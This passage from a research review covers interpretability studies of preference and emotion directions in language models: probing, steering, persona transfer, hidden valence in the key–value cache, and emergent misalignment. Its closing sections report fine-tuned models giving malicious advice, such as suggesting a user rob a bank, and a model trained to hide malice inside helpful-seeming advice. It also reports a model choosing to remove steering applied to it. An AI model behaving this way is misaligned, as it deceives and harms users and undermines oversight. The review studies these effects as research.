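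By default, Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and to avoid harmful requests. A probe could therefore predict many of its choices just by recognizing mathematics, a descriptive feature of the task. Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A descriptive probe and an evaluative one make similar predictions as long as the model keeps liking the same topics, so a researcher has to change the topics or the preferences to tell them apart.

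To test how well a probe predicts utilities on new topics, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained a probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out. The correlation with the measured utilities fell slightly, from 0.867 to 0.834 in Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 in Qwen. As a baseline, they trained a probe on the vectors of a text encoder, which represents what a text is about but makes no choices. This probe did worse than the probes on the two chat models, and the gap was wider on left-out topics.

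Some of the topics resemble each other, however, such as harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate a model. A probe that detected harm would still do fairly well with one of these left out of training, because it could learn to detect harm from the others. The small drop is good evidence that the direction is not tied to one topic, but weaker evidence that it is evaluative.

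Gilg and colleagues also tested how much of Gemma's preference information is shared across topics, using the same cycle of probing and erasing that Ying and colleagues used on truth. After they erased the preference vector, new probes still predicted utilities well on the topics they were trained on, but did much worse on held-out topics. This fits the mixed arrangement of one shared direction and several topic-specific ones. Unlike the general truth direction, the preference vector is probably not just a sum of topic-specific directions, because it works on topics absent from its training.

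The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although the probe was trained without truth labels. The average scores of the two groups differ by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, which corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores are normally distributed. The vector could still be measuring preference rather than truth, because the prompts asked the model to say each statement, and an honest assistant would rather not say something false.

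### Changing the preference and keeping the task

If the preference vector is evaluative, a task's score should change when the model's preference changes, even if the task stays the same. With simple instructions such as "you adore cheese", changes in the scores of tasks about the named subject correlated at about 0.95 with changes in how often the model chose those tasks.

In a harder version, two preferences conflicted. For example, the prompt might describe the model as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious, and the task would be a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt did not specify how much each preference should count, but the change in score still correlated at 0.88 with the change in choices.

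Gilg and colleagues also wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt, then changed only one sentence, from liking something to disliking it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the edited sentence had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks. Both versions mention the same interest, so relevance alone can't explain the result. Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe would not detect the edit, but this is too strong, because the probe's input also includes the edited sentence. Running the text encoder on the same biographies would show how much of the result a description of the whole prompt can account for.

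They did include the encoder in a test with an evil persona that enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a benign one on the same topic, and wrote an answer that fulfilled each request. They then read the probe at the end of the answer. The table shows Gemma's average probe score for the harmful versions minus its average for the benign ones.

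| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector gave higher scores to the harmful versions. The encoder's scores were still higher for the benign versions, but by a smaller margin. Aura, a persona that believes it has subjective experiences, narrowed the gap in the preference vector's scores but did not reverse it, so adding a persona prompt is not enough to cause the reversal.

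The clean reversal occurred only in this setting. When Gilg and colleagues read the probe at the end of the request instead of the answer, the difference shrank towards zero in both models but kept its sign. The same happened at the end of the answer in Qwen. Even in Gemma, the reversed difference was only about a quarter as large as the original. The direction clearly responds to the persona, but there is limited evidence that it fully reflects the evil persona's preferences.

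When the prompt told the model to lie, the encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed, so the encoder is not a purely descriptive baseline. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder probe may have learned some evaluative information, because they trained it on the same utilities. They argue that the reversal shows the encoder is a strong baseline, which makes its failure to reverse under the evil persona more informative. That is fair, but the result also means that a system that makes no choices can produce a reversal from the text alone. A reversal is therefore not enough to show that a model is evaluating the task, and the argument depends heavily on the one setting where the encoder and the preference vector disagree.

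### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between two tasks by adding the preference vector to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. They did this for 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. With the vector scaled to 6% of the average activation's length, the model chose the task where they had added the vector about 99% of the time. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign. A random direction had no effect.

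They chose the range of strengths after seeing these results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, though this choice is very unlikely to explain such a large effect. When they steered only one of the two tasks, the effect was about half as large. With two benign tasks, pushing one down worked much better than pushing one up, perhaps because the model already rates most benign tasks highly.

The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. In the project's earlier report, steering with a direction from layer 31 of Gemma's 62 layers shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though probes predict utilities well at that layer. In later experiments, steering worked best at layer 23 and was effective mainly between layers 17 and 26.

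An experiment with swapped activations may explain this. Gilg and colleagues ran a pair of tasks in one order, then copied the activation at the end of the prompt into a run with the order reversed. If the copied activation reversed the model's choice, it must have carried information about that choice. Copying it at a single layer between 28 and 34 reversed more than half of the choices, but copying it before layer 25 or from layer 35 on reversed almost none. The model therefore seems to compare the tasks and then store its choice at the end of the prompt, after which steering at the task tokens can no longer change it.

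Copying the activation reversed 84% of the choices when the second run contained the same tasks as the first, and still reversed 31% when it contained two unrelated tasks. The activation therefore carried information about position, something like "choose the second one", as well as information about the preferred task.

Williams considers the steering result the strongest evidence so far that a language model compares options on a shared scale and uses that scale to choose. But the preference vector can be only part of the mechanism. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations at every token, only 1% to 2% of Gemma's choices changed, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more of them, 3% to 25%.

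That result is strange if the preference vector affects the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the computation is spread over many directions, so removing this one has little effect. The size of the disturbance may also matter, as it did in the ablation of sentiment. Some dimensions can have large values that are nearly the same for every task. A probe is likely to give them little weight, but a random direction includes them, so removing a random direction may change the activation more. A comparison with random removals that change the activation by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

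The other major weakness is that steering worked well in only one model. In Qwen, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.946 with the measured utilities at layer 38, slightly better than in Gemma, but steering there shifted choices by only 6 percentage points. Steering up to 40 times more strongly did not produce an effect like Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and that steering along a single direction is known to be less effective in such models.

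Sadeghi and Becker's work suggests another reason, that good probes can be poor directions for steering. They estimate how much of the effect remains by multiplying the cosine between a probe and the difference in means (0.25 to 0.46 for their best probes) by how much more strongly one can steer with the probe for the same side effects (1.3 to 1.5 times). The result is between a third and two thirds. Their concepts and models were different, but a loss of that size would not explain why the effect in Qwen was about 15 times smaller than in Gemma.

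The experiment may also have missed the right layers. Gemma's effective range lies between 27% and 42% of the way through the network. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers of Qwen, including those at 25% and 50% but none in between. They also used only ten pairs of tasks, so the null result is weak evidence that Qwen lacks such a direction.

### Seven personas

To find out whether personas share a preference vector or each have their own, Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant in Gemma with six prompted personas: Aura, the evil persona, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They picked these from a larger set so that their preferences would differ. One of the slacker's favourite tasks was to say whether sharks are mammals.

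Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the assistant's preferences and applied it to Gemma's activations under each of the other personas. If the probe always predicted what the assistant would like, it should predict another persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's but at +0.243 with the probe's predictions. The probe also did better than the assistant's utilities for the other five personas. When they trained a probe on each persona and tested it on every other, the probe did better than the training persona's utilities in all 42 combinations.

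A correlation of 0.243 is weak, since it accounts for only about 6% of the variance. The baseline is also not a strict limit, although Gilg and colleagues describe it as one. If two sets of utilities have a correlation of −0.146, a single score that correlates at 0.867 with the first can correlate with the second at up to

0.867 × (−0.146) + √((1 − 0.867²)(1 − 0.146²)) ≈ 0.37.

A score that did not depend on the persona could therefore reach 0.243 if its errors in predicting the assistant's preferences matched what the evil persona likes. This is unlikely to happen by chance in all 42 combinations, but a simple property that many personas like could produce similar errors each time. A better baseline would be the same probe applied to the same tasks without the persona prompt.

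The probes also remain biased towards the persona they were trained on, so the direction only partly follows the active persona. Across 30 combinations of two different non-default personas, one used to train the probe and the other played by the model, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the persona being played.

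Gilg and colleagues did not find that probes trained on other personas drifted especially towards the assistant's preferences. On the view that a single agent underlies all personas, we might expect such a drift if that agent were the assistant. After the researchers accounted for the two personas involved, what remained of the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's.

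Steering gave more uniform results across personas than prediction did. By steering with the direction learned from the assistant, Gilg and colleagues raised how often the six other personas chose a task from about 5% to 95% on average. The direction therefore affects the choices of characters with quite different preferences, even where it predicts those preferences poorly.

It is still uncertain how much of the preference representation personas share. In the earlier report, a probe trained on the default persona had a correlation of −0.16 with the preferences of the same evil character, so the result depends on details of the method. Gilg and colleagues also made their claim more cautious, changing "largely shared across personas" in an earlier abstract to "some preference information transfers" in the revised paper.

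### Preference or compliance

Alternatively, the preference vector may measure how well a task fits the prompt. A prompt that describes an evil character implies that harmful tasks are appropriate, and "you adore cheese" implies that the model should choose cheese. A direction that measured this fit would follow every change of persona without representing what any persona likes.

Some of the steering results fit this explanation. When Gilg and colleagues steered the evil persona in the positive direction on questions about itself, a judge's average rating of its evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The default assistant's rating stayed at about 1 under the same steering. A direction that strengthened obedience to the persona prompt would have much the same effect.

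The researchers' best reply to the objection that steering increases compliance comes from the choices between tasks. If it did, steering either task should push the evil persona towards the harmful one. But the evil persona chose the benign task when they steered that one upward. They also note that they trained the probe without any persona prompt, but concede that the assistant's preferences could still be correlated with compliance.

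Another reply uses characters created by training instead of prompts, so the direction cannot be measuring compliance with a persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had trained to have a particular character, such as sarcastic or poetic. With the best layer for each character, the probe beat the baseline in all eleven. One version was trained to hide malice in advice that seems helpful. Its preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's, and the probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.25.

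These replies make simple compliance with a persona prompt unlikely, but Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the replies do not rule out every explanation based on following instructions or on how much a task stands out. The vector might, for example, mark a task as the one to carry out. That signal would predict choices, respond to prompts and control which task the model completes, much as a general "yes" could explain many of the results on the Valence-Assent Axis. The scores for single tasks are evidence against a signal that arises only during comparison, but a model could represent its readiness to do a task even when there is only one.

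### One model, several sets of preferences

In Gemma, harmful answers score well below benign ones on the preference vector under the default assistant, but slightly above them under the evil persona. Both measurements come from the same direction in the same model, so neither shows values that the model holds under every persona. A researcher who uses the vector to check how a model values harmful tasks therefore has to specify the persona, just as a researcher measuring sentiment has to specify whose attitude it is.

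Williams thinks this dependence is a reason to take seriously the idea that models play roles, since an actor keeps track of what a character wants without wanting it. Other philosophers think the persona really has the preferences, which would then belong to it rather than to the model. Either way, the preferences need not involve pleasure. Williams gives the example of a calm chess player, who can follow the changing value of a position without feeling much about it.

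Preferences can change even if nobody asks the model to play a character. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without any of these contexts. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no context.

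Trhlik and colleagues also measured how many times more a model valued one outcome than another, and compared these ratios across contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios are unstable when a utility is close to zero, so the changes in rank are more reliable evidence. It is also unclear whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what a Reddit user or a student would write. Reading the preference vector in each context could help. If its scores stayed the same while the choices changed, that would suggest that the model was adapting its answers rather than its evaluations.

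Measured preferences may also fail to predict a model's behaviour outside such choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. It recommends testing the link between utilities and behaviour instead of assuming it.

Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, and it then chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. Predictions from the original model's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and predictions from the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the original model's preferences. An audit should find changes in a model's character that no one knows about, but the preference vector could miss them.

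This was one persona in one model, and the Llama characters show that training does not always have this effect. Probes also transfer better when trained on more personas. With 2,000 tasks in both cases, going from one persona to four raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71. Those personas came from prompts, however, so it is not yet known whether using more personas would also improve transfer to a character trained into the model.

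## Emotion vectors and good or bad states attached to neutral labels

The preference vector comes from a model's choices between tasks. Emotions are another way to study valence, because most are clearly good or bad and people can have them about almost anything. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".

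They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. An emotion's vector is the average over its 1,200 stories minus the average over all emotions. They also found the principal components that account for half of the variance in activations on a set of neutral texts, and removed them from every vector.

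### How the topic cancels out

Every topic occurs equally often with every emotion, so the subtraction removes it. To see this, write the average activation for emotion *e* and topic *t* as

h(e,t) = m + a(e) + b(t) + c(e,t),

where m is common to all the stories, a(e) is the effect of the emotion, b(t) is the effect of the topic, and c(e,t) is whatever the emotion changes in that topic alone. Each emotion's average contains the same 100 values of b(t), so they disappear completely when the average over all emotions is subtracted. The 100 values of c(e,t) do not cancel exactly, but if they point in unrelated directions, averaging shrinks them to about a tenth of their length. The result is close to a(e), the part of the emotion that all topics share. Like Du and colleagues' averages of good and bad news, it does not show how large the topic-specific part was.

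Averaging also doesn't remove things that accompany an emotion on every topic. The researchers fixed the topics but not the plots, and a frightened character may well have a racing heart whatever the story is about. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds of this kind probably remain. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises the alternative that the vectors might track the situations that go with emotions.

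The vectors respond to more than emotional wording. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the activation along the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same. Vocabulary doesn't easily explain this result, but a vector for dangerous situations would explain it as well as a vector for terror.

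### From emotions to preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors are related to the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities, had the model choose between them in pairs, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating based on how often the model chose it. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

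They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured activation along the emotion vectors at the words describing it. Activation correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector. Since the activities range from pleasant to criminal, a vector that only detected harmful subjects could also correlate strongly with the scores.

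Steering is better evidence, because it leaves the activity's wording unchanged. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words naming half of the activities raised their Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an even chance of winning to 77%, and a loss of 303 lowers it to 15%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well that vector had predicted preferences.

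The steering strength was half the average length of an activation in several middle layers, whereas Gilg and colleagues needed only 6% to control Gemma's choices. Steering this strong might change how the model represents what an activity is, as well as how attractive it is. The experiment also does not separate valence from the rest of each emotion. "Blissful" and "hostile" differ in more than valence, although the consistent pattern across 35 emotions suggests that valence explains much of the effect.

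### The emotion that matters at this token

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current words and the ones about to follow, whoever it belongs to. The "happy" vector is therefore not a gauge of how happy Claude, or some character, is.

One experiment used eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, such as a message from a user cheerfully ignoring chest pains. The activations at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those just before the reply. The activations just before the reply predicted the reply's emotions better (0.87) than those at the end of the message (0.59). When a text mentioned two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers.

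The researchers also searched for a representation of a character's lasting emotional state, using dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. A classifier for 15 emotions was 39% to 83% accurate on held-out dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for random guessing. But the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

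They did find separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion, and these were nearly perpendicular. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, since both looked much the same when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2". Researchers can therefore use one of these vectors to tell which emotion is active at a single token, but not to tell the assistant's attitude over the whole conversation.

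### Replications in open-weight models

The 171 vectors differ more in valence than in any other dimension. Their first principal component accounts for about 26% of the variance and correlates with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81 for the 45 emotions that have ratings. The second component corresponds to arousal, how intense or calm an emotion is, with a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising and expect that a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same structure.

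*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) tested this with the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which has had no training as an assistant. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and followed the original method closely. The first component again accounted for about 27% of the variance, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72. With only 45 emotions, the difference between 0.72 and 0.81 could easily be chance. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count that result as replicated.

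Some of the valence axis comes from vocabulary alone. When Hollowell averaged the fixed embeddings of the stories' tokens, without running any layer of the model, the first component still correlated at 0.48 with human valence ratings. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18.

Hollowell also looked for the tokens in ordinary documents that activated each vector most. For 53% of the vectors, the top token was a number, punctuation mark, space or function word, compared with 66% for random directions. Sixteen fear-related vectors responded most strongly to many of the same passages, and he describes them as acting like "a single racing-heart detector". The angles between vectors may therefore show fine distinctions between emotions that don't appear in the text that activates the vectors most.

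Another of his results is weaker than it looks. Pairs of vectors with a high cosine also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907 between the two measures across all pairs. Removing differences between whole documents, including their topics, lowered it only to 0.895. But the second measure, the correlation between two vectors' scores, is their Mahalanobis cosine, which equals the ordinary cosine if activations vary equally in every direction. The two measures should therefore agree to some extent for any set of vectors, whether or not they represent emotions.

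Two smaller chat models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, have a valence axis too. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the axis's correlation with human ratings reached 0.76 in Apertus's best layer and 0.83 in Gemma's. In Gemma the correlation peaked before the middle of the network and then collapsed, while in Apertus it was near zero until about the middle and then rose sharply. The overall arrangement of emotions in Gemma hardly changed during the collapse, so the model probably still represented valence, but no longer along the first component.

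The correlation for arousal depended on which model had written the stories. It was at most 0.45 with stories by Gemma and 0.21 with stories by Apertus, whichever model read them. Neither of these replications used steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) steered nine small models and found that the text changed coherently, became repetitive or broke down, depending more on the model's architecture than on its size.

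### A V with neutral at the bottom

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion to study how emotions are arranged inside language models. They asked three models to name the emotion in each comment and kept the activations for correct answers. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. They then placed the emotions on a map that matched these distances as closely as possible.

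The map is shaped like a V, with neutral near the bottom and the positive and negative emotions along the two arms, much like the banana shape that Lyngbaek and colleagues found for sentiment. Psychologists have found a similar shape in people's ratings, because strongly positive or negative feelings tend to be more intense than neutral ones. With this shape, the choice of baseline can matter a lot. If neutral is at (0, 0), a good emotion at (1, 1) and a bad one at (−1, 1), where the first number is valence and the second is intensity, the steps from neutral to good and from neutral to bad are perpendicular, but the difference between good and bad, (2, 0), lies entirely on the valence axis.

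The bend is mild, and Choi and Weber conclude that straight directions are a good approximation. But they did not control for topic, so some of the distance between emotions may come from differences in topic.

They also steered a Llama model with 70 billion parameters towards joy or anger as it wrote single sentences. Three raters gave the joyful sentences an average of 7.29 out of 10 for positive tone and the angry ones 1.08. The angry sentences scored only 2.43 for coherence, compared with 8.45 for the joyful ones, and about 40% of their recognizable words were expletives. Because steering towards anger made the writing mostly incoherent, the six-point gap overstates how well steering controls tone.

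### Two zones and the key–value cache

In all these experiments, the model already had some reason to treat the text or activity as good or bad. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) instead tried to give value to neutral labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". This is the most direct test so far of whether a model can attach valence to an arbitrary object.

The test relies on how a transformer stores earlier text. For each token, every attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value (a technical term unrelated to good or bad). A token's key determines how much weight later tokens give it, and its value is the information they receive from it. The model saves both in a key–value (KV) cache so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Steering at a token changes the keys and values that later layers compute for it,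 and these changes stay in the cache after the steering stops.

Berg and Kaiser built a valence direction from short first-person passages about four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They took the difference in means between the positive and negative passages and removed the ten main components of neutral passages. The passages describe everyday events, such as simmering soup or a login page that keeps reloading.

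In each session, the model visits two zones six times each and writes a few sentences about its "present experience" there. The researchers add the valence direction during the visits to one zone, chosen at random, and switch it off for the other. With steering off, they then ask the model which zone it wants to continue in. They measure the choice as

margin = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone).

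Steering changed what the model wrote. It described birdsong and lush forests in zones with positive steering, and flickering lights and oppressive silence in zones with negative steering. The model could have made its choice by rereading these descriptions. When the researchers processed the same text again without steering, the descriptions alone affected the choice.

They therefore ran a version in which all the visible text, including the labels and the final question, is the same in every condition. The model first writes all the descriptions without steering. The researchers then feed this text back in and add the valence direction only while the model processes the turns about one zone. Because the text is the same, any difference in the model's choice must come from the cache.

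In OLMo-2-32B, the margin rose steadily as the steering went from negative to positive. In one example session that Berg and Kaiser print in full, the model already preferred the steered zone without steering, with a margin of 1.78 (odds of about 6 to 1). Full positive steering raised the margin to 3.53 (about 34 to 1). Across the models, the effect was about as large with the fixed text as with text written under steering.

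Five of the seven models showed a clear effect: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did not.

### Valence or disturbance

Any strong push might make a zone stand out, so the researchers repeated the test with 24 random directions of the same length. In OLMo, these had much smaller effects than the valence direction, centred near zero. The researchers also tried directions for indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow, which were nearly perpendicular to the valence direction. In the five models with a clear effect, all three had smaller effects than valence. Some shifted the choice the same way whether they were added or subtracted, as a general reaction to being disturbed would. The fast–slow control is useful because most of the positive states are calm, so the valence direction could partly measure calmness. In some models, though,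 the control directions did not change even the model's answers about its surroundings, scale or pace as intended, so they are weaker controls there.

When Berg and Kaiser instead asked which zone to avoid, the effect of steering reversed in every model that had shown one. This rules out the simplest version of a general "yes", in which steering only marks a zone as the one to name, so the model names it more often whichever question is asked. With both questions combined, valence had a larger effect than the strongest random direction in all seven models, although in Qwen3-32B this came entirely from the "avoid" question.

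To test whether steering also changed what the models remembered about a zone, the researchers asked them to repeat its first description word for word. Accuracy stayed about the same in five models and fell at high steering strengths in Gemma and Mistral. In most cases, then, steering changed the zone's value without impairing recall of its description, as the test of selective intervention requires. Positive steering made the models favour a zone even when each visit consisted only of the zone's name and an empty reply.

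A model can therefore hold a value for an object separately from its description of the object. A single direction, built from passages about soup and login pages, worked for labels drawn at random. If value and topic were fused, as in the cheese and war example, liking a zone would be a change specific to that zone, and we wouldn't expect that direction to produce it.

The experiment does not show that models normally store values this way, because the researchers added the value themselves. They steered at full strengths between 15% and 70% of the typical activation length, although in the three models where they tried weaker steering, the effect was still detectable at one thirty-second of full strength. The labels were also meaningless, so there was no existing value to overcome. Berg and Kaiser suggest repeating the test with tasks that models already like or dislike.

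### Whose visit it was

The model might have stored the valence as its own experience of the zone or as a property of the zone. To find out which, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them, and steered only the descriptions. The table shows the effect of steering Maya's visits on the model's own choice, divided by the effect of steering the model's visits.

| Question to the model | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
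|---|---|---|---|
| Which zone to continue in | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Which zone to leave | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Both combined | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Ratios near 1 mean that it hardly mattered who made the visit. When Maya and the model both visited the zones in one conversation, the model's visits affected its own choice somewhat more than Maya's visits did, and Maya's visits had more effect on the model's prediction of her choice. But steering changed the model's predictions for Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it changed the model's own choice.

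The valence thus seems to be attached mainly to the zone, where it affects predictions about anyone who has to choose. This fits the earlier finding that emotion vectors are not tied to one character. Sofroniew and colleagues suggested that a lasting emotional state might be stored in keys and values. The zone experiments show that valence can last there, but not that it is stored as a character's state.

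### Removing the steering

OLMo also received tools that could apply or remove the steering, but was not told what the steering did. It removed full negative steering in about 35% of the rounds and half-strength negative steering in 21%, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive steering. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than when no steering had been imposed. In this experiment the model could see the text it had written under steering, so its choice to remove the steering may not have depended on the cache.

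Researchers treat this kind of avoidance in animals as a sign that a state is bad for the animal. Berg and Kaiser argue that the models meet several of the same behavioural criteria, but they do not conclude that the models experience anything, and their data neither show that they do nor rule it out.

### When the link to choice appears

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo from four stages of training. Hidden valence had almost no effect on choice in the base model. The effect was still small after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The valence direction barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.995 between all four versions. Training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation of valence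 to the model's choices.

Part of the increase may have little to do with hidden valence, because the visible descriptions also barely influenced the base model, which may have been bad at answering the question. This explains the rise between supervised fine-tuning and DPO less convincingly, since a fine-tuned model has already learned to follow instructions. The comparison covers only one family of models, so it is not yet known whether preference training has the same effect in others.

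## Training on one subject and testing on others

Training offers an indirect test of whether a model represents attitudes separately from topics. Training that changes the model's attitude toward one topic should also change its attitude toward others if it evaluates everything with one quantity, but not if it uses a separate quantity for each topic.

In the example of cheese and war, suppose a model's approval of something is the dot product of its activation and a set of weights, and training on cheese moves those weights along the difference between the activations for liked and disliked cheese. The gap in approval between liked and disliked sentences about war then changes as much as the gap for cheese in the separate arrangement, half as much in the mixed arrangement, and not at all in the fused arrangement.

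### From insecure code to bank robbery

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this spread emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published their work. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

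Training on subjects other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not cause broad misalignment.

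Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a shared direction behind this spread. They found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misaligned answers across models, as Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also share attention heads. They trained three versions of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each version, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's new output moved the original model along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Restoring the original output of each version's top five heads lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 51% to 13% for finance, 42%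 to 11% for sports and 39% to 23% for medicine.

The overlap between the heads may partly come from the method. All three directions were differences in means over the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical version wrote, so they could be similar just because the texts were the same. Nadaf instead compared how training moved the activations of three larger models. Their movements had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. Training on good advice would have been a stricter baseline, because some of the shared movement may come from learning to give advice of any kind.

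### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and remain harmless otherwise. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that models reach the general solution much more easily, using measures of efficiency and stability, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

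The mixed arrangement offers one possible reason. The smallest weight change that has a given effect on cheese runs along (2, 0, 2), and it also affects war. A change that doesn't affect war runs along (2, −1, 1) and must be 15% larger to have the same effect on cheese. If many other topics must also stay the same, the change must be up to 41% larger. Training data about cheese alone don't penalize effects on other topics, so they don't favor these larger changes.

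Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrower solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run both fitted the training data better and behaved better on other questions. On the two largest sets of questions, the biggest such advantage in behaviour was about 4 points out of 100. Every run used the same data, which contained no examples of good behaviour on other subjects, so the result does not rule out narrow solutions.

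They also measured how training changed the activation at the end of each prompt. Using the 128 main directions of change on the training prompts, they reconstructed the changes on unrelated prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Training on one subject therefore causes similar changes in how the model processes other subjects. But the comparison did not include a model trained on good advice, so the shared change may not be evaluative. Even training on the most upvoted chemistry answers from Stack Overflow caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers caused more.

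### A bad value or a bad character

A change in behaviour can spread from one topic to another even if the topics share no valence axis. For example, the fused arrangement could also include a number *p* for the character the model is playing, which is 1 for a helpful assistant and −1 for a villain. The model's approval could then be *p* × (cheese number − 3) for cheese and *p* × (war number − 3) for war. Training on cheese alone could make *p* negative, which would reverse the model's approval of both cheese and war.

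A control experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues favours this kind of explanation. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model may have learned what kind of assistant gives insecure code to someone who did not ask for it, since the reason for the request should have mattered little if the model had simply learned that insecure code is good. Nadaf did not reproduce this contrast in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the educational version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than the insecure one (1.8% to 5.2%).

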